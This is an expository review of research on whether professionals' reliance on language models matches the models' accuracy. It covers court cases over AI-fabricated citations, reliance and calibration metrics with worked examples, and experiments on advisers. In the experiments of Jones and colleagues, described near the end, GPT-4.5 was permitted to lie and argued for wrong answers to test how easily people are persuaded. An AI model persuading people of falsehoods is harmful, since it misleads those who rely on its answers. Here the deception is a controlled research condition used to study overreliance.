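# Does professionals' reliance on language models track the models' accuracy?

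## What it means for reliance to match accuracy

Language models are programs that write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals now use them in daily work. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' medical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of their queries concerned clinical decisions. The models' replies are often right but sometimes wrong, so users must decide whether to act on each one, check it or set it aside. Researchers in psychology, economics, medicine and human–computer interaction study how people make that decision, and whether they rely on the models more where the models are more accurate.

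In a Delaware lawsuit that began in 2025, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, one of the state's most prominent firms, filed a brief with AI-generated errors. It attributed made-up quotations to real cases. *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that when the problem came to light, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He also insisted to the court that the underlying legal propositions were accurate. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalize the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026). He probably knew the risk, because he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, points out that changing the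 punctuation was easier than opening the cited decisions and comparing them with the argument, which someone still had to do.

Lawyers can also err by refusing to use AI tools. Within days of the Delaware judge's order of July 1, 2026, a British legal taskforce warned that lawyers who refuse to use AI at all may face liability for that refusal, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* (2026).

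### The question before language models

Decades ago, specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found that people in cockpits and factories relied on automation both too much and too little. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation*, which opens with three cases. Pilots trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take over before the plane crashed. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named the two failures misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Lee and See argued that both depend in part on calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what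 the automation can do, and that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. They also sorted people's reasons for trusting a machine into performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). Nearly all later work on reliance and AI uses some of these terms.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Trust is a person's attitude or belief that a tool will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, and researchers measure it by observing what the person does. Lee and See describe how trust can lead to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

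Circumstances often separate reliance from trust. A physician may think highly of OpenEvidence but not use it because her patient is deteriorating and she has no time to type a question. A junior lawyer may think poorly of the firm's chatbot but still paste its summary into a memo because the memo is due at midnight. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the motives that can change reliance independently of trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. The Delaware lawyer's conduct is similarly ambiguous. He may have stood by the brief because he believed what it said about the cases, or because it already bore his name.

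Researchers do not distinguish consistently between "trust" and "reliance". *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* covers both "subjective reliance", meaning willingness to rely, and what people do. A study's measurements are therefore a better guide than its title to which of these it examined.

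*The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives the common short definitions of overreliance as accepting incorrect output and underreliance as rejecting correct output. These definitions are useful in laboratory studies but too strict for professional work. Suppose a tool drafts routine letters and gets two in a hundred wrong. Checking a letter takes ten minutes, and correcting a wrong one after it is sent takes an hour. Checking all hundred would take nearly 17 hours and save two, so a clerk can reasonably skip the checks and accept two wrong letters. If the tool calculated drug doses instead, checking would be worth the time because a mistake could seriously harm a patient. For professional work, then, overreliance is better understood as accepting wrong output when one's own answer, or a check worth the effort, would have been better.

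Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have improved the result. Irlenbusch notes that people sometimes resist AI on principle, out of concern for agency or dignity, and that such resistance is not always a misjudgement of the tool. Genuine underreliance is easy to overlook. Courts fine lawyers for invented quotations, but incident registers seldom record a doctor rejecting a correct suggestion. *The Decision to Verify* calls underreliance understudied and possibly as harmful as overreliance.

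Professionals can use a model heavily without overrelying on it. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers, attributes overreliance to poorly calibrated trust, whatever the amount of use. It also counts the decision to consult a model at all, when documentation or a colleague might serve better, as part of appropriate reliance. For the same reason, adherence, the share of a tool's suggestions that workers use with or without edits, is weak evidence of calibration by itself. As Irlenbusch argues, nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance without evidence of how good the system was.

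Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. It means following an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. A pharmacist shows the first form if he enters the standard dose the software suggested even though the chart in front of him records kidney failure. He shows the second if he overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. People can also overrely without this bias, for instance when nothing on the page looks wrong and they skip a quick check that would have caught the error.

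Calibrated reliance is reliance that fits the tool's real accuracy, given the stakes and the cost of checking.

### Three questions inside one

"Does reliance track accuracy?" is really three questions, and the same person can do well on one of them and badly on another.

One question is whether people rely more on more accurate tools, and rely more on a given tool for the tasks it does better. Lee and See called this kind of matching "resolution" when it concerned degrees of capability and "functional specificity" when it concerned the separate functions of one machine. A tax adviser who lets a model summarise rulings but does the arithmetic herself shows functional specificity, provided that the model is better at summarising rulings than at arithmetic.

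Reliance can also match accuracy over time, rising as people watch a tool succeed and falling as they watch it fail. People base this adjustment on the tool's track record, its past rate of right answers as they have seen it or been told of it. They can form a sound view of that record only if they get ground-truth feedback, which means learning the correct answer after a decision. An adjustment in the right direction can still go too far. Irlenbusch cites research on algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. If the algorithm still does better than they do, avoiding it is underreliance.

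Discrimination means accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 answers from a model, 60 of them right, and each accept 60. The first accepts 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the split expected from choosing at random. The second accepts 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Both reviewers' acceptance rates match the model's accuracy, so those rates can't be used to identify which reviewer discriminates.

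*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, defines appropriate reliance as requiring people to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. By this definition, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even if performance improves. This seems too strict. If a tool errs once in a thousand trivial cases, accepting everything may be sensible, even though it involves no such judgment. The review's point is much stronger where a single error can do serious harm, because high average accuracy does not help a patient who receives the wrong dose.

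Discrimination is also the hardest of the three, because the user must know something independent of the answer. People often consult a model when they lack that knowledge. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study that Harvard Medical School described, reports that 35% to 88% of doctors' questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. The study did not measure whether the answers were right.

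### Why language models are a hard case

An operator can learn how well a paper-mill controller works because its job is limited. A professional may use a language model to answer a dosing question, write a letter to an insurer and summarise a trial within a few minutes. The model's accuracy may differ across these tasks, and nothing on the screen shows the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can foster an illusion of universal competence, and they cite evidence that people struggle to apply what they learned about a model's successes and failures in one domain to another. Clinicians use OpenEvidence for insurers' authorisation requests as well as for clinical decisions. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues examined OpenEvidence's pharmacy advice and found dosing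 errors for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and a summary of research that did not apply to a question about managing miscarriage. A clinician could have learned almost nothing about that dose from months of good insurance letters. Published tests may not help her either, because most cover diagnosis and examination questions, while a third of real queries concern treatment, according to the French summary.

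Ibrahim and colleagues note that models state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, so an answer's wording gives little warning. Some wording even suggests evidence that the reader cannot see. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, imagine an assistant that replies, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday," without showing the notice. In the conversations they analysed, nearly a third of replies used attribution language of this general kind, and about one in 75 contained a web address. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lawyers cited decisions that did not exist, which a search for the case names could expose. The Delaware brief had a subtler form of the same weakness, because its case names were genuine and the problem could be found only by reading the decisions.

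When a model's output is open-ended, it is unclear what counts as accepting it. Much of the older research used systems that gave a single label, which a user could accept or reject. A language model's reply of several hundred words can contain a sound recommendation, a bad reason for it and one false figure. The user may keep the outline, drop a paragraph and ask for another draft. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the case of someone who agrees with a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation, where it is unclear whether that person relied on the model. For personal or career advice, there may also be no agreed right answer against which to judge the model's accuracy.

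Errors also surface late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware sanctioned two lawyers over AI-invented authorities in a brief from the previous year. In litigation, an opponent has a motive to look for errors. An internal memo or a treatment plan may never get such a reader, and the user will then count an undetected error as a success. If the user's track record with a tool consists mostly of outputs that nobody has challenged, the tool will seem more accurate than it is.

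Finally, developers replace their models every few months, sometimes without changing the product's name. A user who has learned where the old model fails may be too cautious with the new one, or too trusting on a task where the new one is worse. Ibrahim and colleagues ask developers to tell users about such changes so that users can adjust. Research findings also become outdated, because each describes certain people using a certain model for a certain task. If a study finds that reliance matches accuracy, the match has to be measured again when the model changes.

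Ibrahim and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the difficulty, because errors become harder to detect as the output grows more convincing. They are probably right about detection, but that does not settle how much harm results. If errors become rare enough, accepting every answer does less total harm than before, even when nobody can spot the remaining errors, and rejecting good answers does more harm.

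### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that demonstrated accuracy drives reliance. It follows from Lee and See's performance basis for trust, which holds that operators tend to trust a machine that reliably achieves their goals. If the hypothesis holds for language models, people who see a better track record should rely on a model more, people who see failures should rely on it less, and experience with good feedback should bring reliance closer to the model's actual accuracy.

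The rival hypothesis is that reliance grows with fluency and confident style, meaning wording, length, tone or polish that suggests certainty, whether or not the content is right. The reasoning is that users may mistake stylistic polish for reliability, as Ibrahim and colleagues warn. If the hypothesis holds, professionals should accept the same answer more often when it is reworded assertively, and should accept wrong answers about as often as right ones worded with equal confidence. Long experience without feedback should do very little to correct their reliance.

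Professionals' reliance on a model could depend partly on its accuracy and partly on how well it writes, and deadlines or workload could increase reliance regardless of either. These two qualities are hard to separate in ordinary use because a more accurate model may also write better prose, so users who come to rely on it more could be responding to either. An experimenter can separate them by changing the model's track record while keeping its wording fixed, or the reverse.

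## How reliance is scored against accuracy

Testing either hypothesis requires a measure of how well people's reliance fits a model's accuracy, and researchers have not settled on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 studies, of which 16 reported how often final decisions were right, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. The choice matters because the same behaviour can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

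In an invented example, three tax advisers, Ada, Ray and Sara, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a client may deduct an expense. They write down an answer, read a language model's answer and then settle on a final one. Their first answers are identical, so they differ only in how they respond to the model. Both the advisers' first answer and the model's answer are right on 55 questions, and both are wrong on 10. Only the advisers are right on another 10, and only the model is right on 25. Each adviser working alone would therefore get 65 right, and the model alone gets 80. The advisers' first answers differ from the model's only on the 35 questions where one is right and the other wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same.

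Ada always takes the model's answer and gets 80 right. Ray has heard that the model is right 80% of the time, so he takes its answer on 80% of the questions, picked at random, and keeps his own on the rest. He can expect 77 right answers (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 65). Sara uses her judgement, switching to the model's answer on 20 of the 25 questions where only the model is right and keeping her own on 5 of the 10 where only she is right. With the 55 easy ones, she gets 80 right.

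Ray's rate of reliance equals the model's accuracy exactly, and he does worst.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the model's. Ada scores 100%, Ray 93% and Sara 90%. An adviser who never opened the model's answers would still score 65%, because the first answers already match the model's on 65 questions. Ibrahim and colleagues object to the measure because it does not distinguish relying on a model from happening to agree with it.

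The switch rate, which is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the model's, avoids that problem. Ada changes 35 of her 100 answers, Ray 28 and Sara 25. As shares of the 35 disagreements alone, these are 100%, 80% and 71%, so readers need to know which denominator a study used. Neither version depends on who was right. Sara would have the same switch rate if she had switched on 15 of the 25 disagreements where the model was right and all 10 where it was wrong, but she would have got only 70 answers right.

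Weight of advice extends the idea to numbers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a lawyer values a claim at $100,000, the model puts it at $200,000 and the lawyer revises the estimate to $150,000, the weight is 0.5. On a yes-or-no question the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average over the disagreements is the switch rate. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's and erratic when the two are close. It also does not depend on the claim's true value, so it would be 0.5 whether the claim was worth $100,000 and the lawyer should not have moved, or $200,000 and the lawyer should have moved further.

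Equal rates of reliance and accuracy do not show that reliance is calibrated. In an example from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), a model is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it on 7 of 10. The person may get anywhere from four to all ten decisions right, depending on which of the model's answers they follow.

Their bookkeeping also gives a quick test of whether a person improves on the model's accuracy. On yes-or-no decisions, final accuracy minus the model's accuracy equals the share of all decisions that are correct overrides minus the share that are wrong overrides. Sara overrides the model ten times, five rightly and five wrongly, so her final accuracy is the same as Ada's.

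### Switching to right advice and holding out against wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that bring in the truth:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

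Ada scores 1 for taking good advice and 0 for resisting bad advice, Ray scores 0.8 and 0.2, and Sara scores 0.8 and 0.5. The two scores now show Sara's advantage over Ray, which is that she takes good advice as often as he does but resists bad advice more.

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Older studies include these cases. Sara accepted 15 of the model's 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance rate is 75% by the older method. She had also got 10 of those 15 questions wrong on her own, and without them the rate is 5 in 10, or 50%. A reader who compares overreliance rates across studies can easily mistake this difference in counting for a difference in behaviour.

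Some researchers combine how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice into one score for appropriate reliance. If a model is usually right, people can raise this score by following it more, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment where this seems to have happened. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

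It may be impossible to score perfectly on both ratios. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If all of a model's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model. Ada's scores of 1 and 0 would then be the right ones. Her ratios would be the same whether she gave up on judging the answers or correctly saw that she couldn't.

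### Sensitivity and bias

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to reliance, and *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the usual formulas for turning a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F into two scores:

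sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into units of the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often. The criterion measures bias, and is negative for someone who leans towards accepting. Over the disagreements, the hit rate H is the same as relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate F is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Sara has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so her sensitivity is 0.84 and her criterion is −0.42. Ray has 80% for both, so his sensitivity is 0 and his criterion is −0.84. Ada has 100% for both, so she tells right advice from wrong no better than Ray, but Z is infinite at 100%, so an analyst has to adjust her rates slightly before computing either measure.

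Comparing the two rates also changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a text classifier that was not a language model. Those who saw no explanations gave up a right first answer for wrong advice 28% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30% of the time, so they were almost as likely to accept bad advice as good. The researchers took the 72% of right answers kept as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but a general reluctance to change answers would produce much the same figures. These are group averages over different sets of reviews, so they don't rule out that some participants could tell good advice from bad.

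Sensitivity has weaknesses too. It gives every error the same weight, whether the result is a loss of a few dollars or a lawsuit. It is also misleading unless the cases where the adviser and the model initially agree are left out. If all 100 questions are included, an adviser who never reads the model's answers can still have a sensitivity of 0.49, because her own answers match 55 of its 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, and each match counts as acceptance.

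### Measuring the loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the usual definitions, which Ray's results illustrate. He scores below the model alone, which suggests that he should have followed it more, but he wrongly accepts its answer on 8 questions and wrongly rejects it on only 5, which suggests that he should have followed it less.

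Their solution is to compare a real person with an ideal one. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Then they compute four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following oneself. For the advisers it is 80.
- The benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker would score with both answers and the case file to hand. If the file always contains enough to settle who is right, it is 90.
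- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach while switching exactly as often as the real person does.
- The last is the person's actual score.

The difference between benchmark and baseline, here 10, is the most that combining person and model can add, and it serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

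discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Sara switches on 25 of the 35 disagreements, as the ideal adviser does. Her reliance loss is therefore zero, and her whole shortfall of 10 comes from switching on the wrong questions. Ada switches on all 35. The best possible score at that rate is 80, so her whole shortfall is reliance loss. Ray switches on 28, where the best possible score is 87. He loses 3 by switching too often and another 10 by choosing blindly which questions to switch on.

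| | Ada (always follows) | Ray (follows 80% at random) | Sara (uses judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 80 | 77 | 80 |
| Agreement with the model | 100% | 93% | 90% |
| Switches, out of 35 disagreements | 35 | 28 | 25 |
| Relative AI reliance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | undefined | 0 | 0.84 |
| Reliance loss | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
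| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ada's discrimination loss is zero because she accepts every answer, which leaves her no choice about which ones to accept. The zero doesn't show that she can tell right answers from wrong ones, so discrimination loss has to be read together with the reliance level.

Separating the two losses is useful because they call for different remedies. Ada might improve if someone showed her that the model errs on a fifth of the questions. Sara already relies on it at the right rate and needs help judging particular answers. Guo and colleagues found Sara's pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which online workers answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The workers followed the AI too often, as Bansal and others had suspected, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following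 it on the wrong questions.

The benchmark is the weak point, because nobody knows how much a case file reveals about who is right. If it reveals nothing, the ideal adviser follows the model on every disagreement, the benchmark falls to 80 and there is no loss to divide up. Guo and colleagues therefore compute an upper and a lower estimate. They also acknowledge that their framework assumes a choice between two recommendations, which suits a tax ruling better than a number or a draft letter that the user rewrites.

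### Gaps in confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) scores what people believe about a model's answers, whereas the measures so far score what people do. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the researchers treated these probabilities, which users normally don't see, as the model's confidence. They then showed people the model's explanation and asked how likely its answer was to be right. In one of their illustrations, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's confidence in the answer is 95%.

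They score each set of confidence ratings in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with the share of right answers in each band:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap is the difference between people's and the model's calibration scores, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

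Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ray gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. His calibration error is zero because his confidence matches the model's accuracy, but his AUC is 0.5 (counting ties as half) because he rates all the answers alike. Sara accepts 90 answers, of which 75 are right, and gives each a 95% chance. She rejects the other 10, of which 5 are right, and gives each a 50% chance. Her calibration error is about 0.11 and her AUC is 0.59. She is overconfident, but her ratings are more useful than Ray's because they do slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the model's own confidence had a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUC of 0.75 on the same questions, Sara's calibration gap would be about 0.08 and her discrimination gap about 0.16.

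*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction in models, between confidence that matches the average error rate and confidence that identifies which answers are wrong. In its example, a model with well-calibrated confidence gets 25% of its answers wrong. Lowering that to 5% by withholding the doubtful answers would also discard more than half of the right ones. Showing users a model's confidence would therefore help them only as far as that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

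Calibration error ignores direction, so the same value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also takes a lot of data to calculate. Steyvers and colleagues had to compute it for whole groups because each person had rated too few answers. In their experiments, people separated right from wrong answers much less well than the models' own confidence did, but this result concerns belief rather than reliance.

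### When checking pays

None of these measures includes the option that professionals use most naturally when in doubt, which is to look the answer up. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong, an error that slips through costs L, and a check costs k and always finds the error. Without the check the expected loss is p × L. With it the loss is k. Checking pays when

p × L > k, or equivalently p > k ÷ L

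If an error wastes 60 minutes and a check takes 5, the threshold error rate is 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. With a model that is 95% accurate, a user who skips the check loses 3 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes it would take, so the user should skip it. The average loss rises to 9 minutes at 85% accuracy, and the user should check. Accepting unchecked output can therefore be reasonable, as it was for the clerk with the routine letters.

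Higher stakes greatly raise the accuracy at which checking stops being worthwhile. If an invented quotation in a brief would take a lawyer 40 hours to repair, a 5-minute check is worth making until the model is right more than 99.8% of the time. The threshold is lower when checks miss some errors. If an error takes an hour to repair and a 5-minute check finds only half of the errors, checking a model that is 85% accurate saves an average of 4.5 minutes, which is less than the check takes.

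The p in the rule is the chance that this answer is wrong, and average accuracy gives only a first estimate of it. A professional's own first answer can improve the estimate. Where the tax advisers agree with the model, it is wrong on 10 of 65 questions, or 15%. Where they disagree, it is wrong on 10 of 35, or 29%. If a check takes 10 minutes and a missed error still loses 60, following the model without any checks loses 1,200 minutes over the 100 questions, and checking every answer takes 1,000. Checking only the disagreements takes 950, including the time lost to the 10 errors on which the advisers and the model agree. The saving is small, and it disappears if the advisers would not otherwise have worked out a first answer, because that takes time too.

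A check is also worthless if its result cannot change what the user does. A lawyer who has already decided to drop an argument gains nothing by verifying its citations. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which language models, not people, decide whether to rely on an unreliable partner. In one scenario, a test costs 0.30 and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. In the scenarios about which source to test before replacing one, the models bought 108 tests that weren't worth the price, including 61 that could not have reduced later costs at all.

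Chu and Huang also count what a user learns from a check that can inform later decisions, which the simple rule leaves out. An early check on a new tool can be worth making even when the benefit for that one answer doesn't justify the effort, because the user can update her estimate of p by Bayes' rule and apply it to the next hundred answers.

### What a workplace has to record

A workplace can compute the ratios, the sensitivity and Guo and colleagues' losses if it records four things for each case: the professional's answer before seeing the model's, the model's answer, the final decision and the correct answer. The agreement rate requires only the model's answer and the final decision, while the switch rate also requires the professional's first answer. The confidence gaps require the correct answer, the user's stated probability and the model's probability. A manager applying the checking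 rule needs an error rate for the type of task and an estimate of what errors and checks cost.

Laboratory studies routinely record people's answers before showing them the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* did so, but 20 of the 22 also used laypeople or other novices. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before seeing the AI's, and that asking for one may anchor them to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* describes a method that replaces the first answer with a control group working without AI. Suppose that 60% of the control group get a question right, and 80% of those who see the model's right answer do. The advice raised accuracy by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated hit rate is 50%. This method works for groups, but it can't show whether a given professional can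 tell right advice from wrong.

Usage records usually contain the model's answer and sometimes whether the user kept it, which is enough to measure adherence. They usually lack the correct answer and the user's own answer before seeing the model's, so they cannot show whether a kept suggestion was right or whether the user would have written the same thing anyway. For open-ended work, where even the final decision is hard to identify, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text people adopt and whether they achieve their goals.

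A workplace could collect the missing entries for a sample of cases and have an expert determine the correct answers afterwards. The sample would have to be large. Sara's score for resisting wrong advice is based on only 10 of her 100 questions, and 5 out of 10 is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. More accurate models require even larger samples, because a model that is 99% accurate gives only about 10 wrong answers in 1,000, and the professional would have been right without the model on only some of those.

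Surveys usually lack all four entries. They ask people how much they trust or use a tool in general, and the answers are a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues argue in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) that a general trust rating cannot show calibration, because that requires comparing people's judgements with the system's performance case by case. Even asking about each case may not be enough. In their study, 418 British laypeople rated an AI's assessments of skin lesions one at a time, and they struggled to separate how much they trusted an assessment from how accurate they thought it was.

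## Experiments that vary the model's track record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's demonstrated accuracy drives people's reliance on it. They ran four experiments in which they set in advance how often the model would be right, and they publicly registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. The model's record greatly affected reliance when people learned the correct answers, but had no measurable effect when they did not.

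### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). The questions were hard, and students in the first experiment got only 49% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, usually for about a minute, and answered them again.

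The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

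In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The helpful adviser was right in all four of the first conversations, and the unhelpful one was wrong in all four. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students with the helpful adviser switched to its answer, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers, and the three rates were nearly the same, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

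Both experiments ended on a question that the participant had been very unsure about, which made switching easy. The researchers estimated that people so unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. The third experiment was a harder test because it ended on the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser's last argument was therefore always for a wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose which students received feedback. Among students who received it, 67% gave in to a helpful adviser and 21% to an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract quotes these four percentages, which come from only the third of the four experiments.

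The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation of each experiment.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, confident participants | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
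| 3: GPT-4.5, confident participants | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint, confident participants | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, confident participants | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, mostly confident participants | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person, mostly confident participants | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### Following the record without judging the answer

A good record also led people to accept wrong answers. In the third experiment, two-thirds of the students who had seen a helpful adviser succeed gave up a correct answer of which they had been almost certain. Their choice was reasonable on the evidence, because the adviser had been right four times out of four, while 45% of the answers that participants across the experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The students ended up with a wrong answer because the researchers had arranged for the adviser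 to be wrong on the fifth question. The same reasoning does not justify the choice of the 61% in the first experiment who followed an adviser after it had made four straight errors.

Students in the first experiment adjusted their reliance to the adviser's record, but they could not tell from its arguments whether an answer was right. In the last conversation they switched 76% of the time when the adviser was right and 82% when it was wrong. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.2, not significantly different from zero. The students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

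Participants were somewhat better at telling true arguments from false ones when they were more confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the language-model conversations from all four experiments, using only those where the adviser's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Participants switched answers in 81% of cases when the model argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for someone 90% confident. Professionals often consult a model because they are unsure, which is when participants were least able to tell true arguments from false ones.

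Without feedback, participants also failed to learn from wrong advice that they had rejected. In the early conversations of the second experiment, when their confidence was high, they accepted a contrary answer from the helpful adviser 83% of the time and from the unhelpful one 53%. Yet by the last conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. A lawyer might similarly strike out one doubtful citation and keep trusting the tool that produced it.

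Students' opinions of the advisers tracked accuracy more closely than their reliance did. In the second experiment, they estimated that the helpful adviser had erred less often than the unhelpful one, but they relied on the two equally. In the first, most students followed the unhelpful adviser, yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

### Bare hints and human advisers

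Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. In the last round, averaged over the experiment's conditions, hints persuaded 17% of participants and conversations persuaded 42%. The adviser's record mattered for hints too, but again only when participants received feedback. On their main measure, Jones and colleagues found no evidence that a good record helped a conversational adviser more than it helped a hint. The simplest interpretation is that people learned whether the adviser's choice was a useful clue, and that arguments persuaded them further whatever the record. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a confident style, because the conversations added reasons, rapport and length together.

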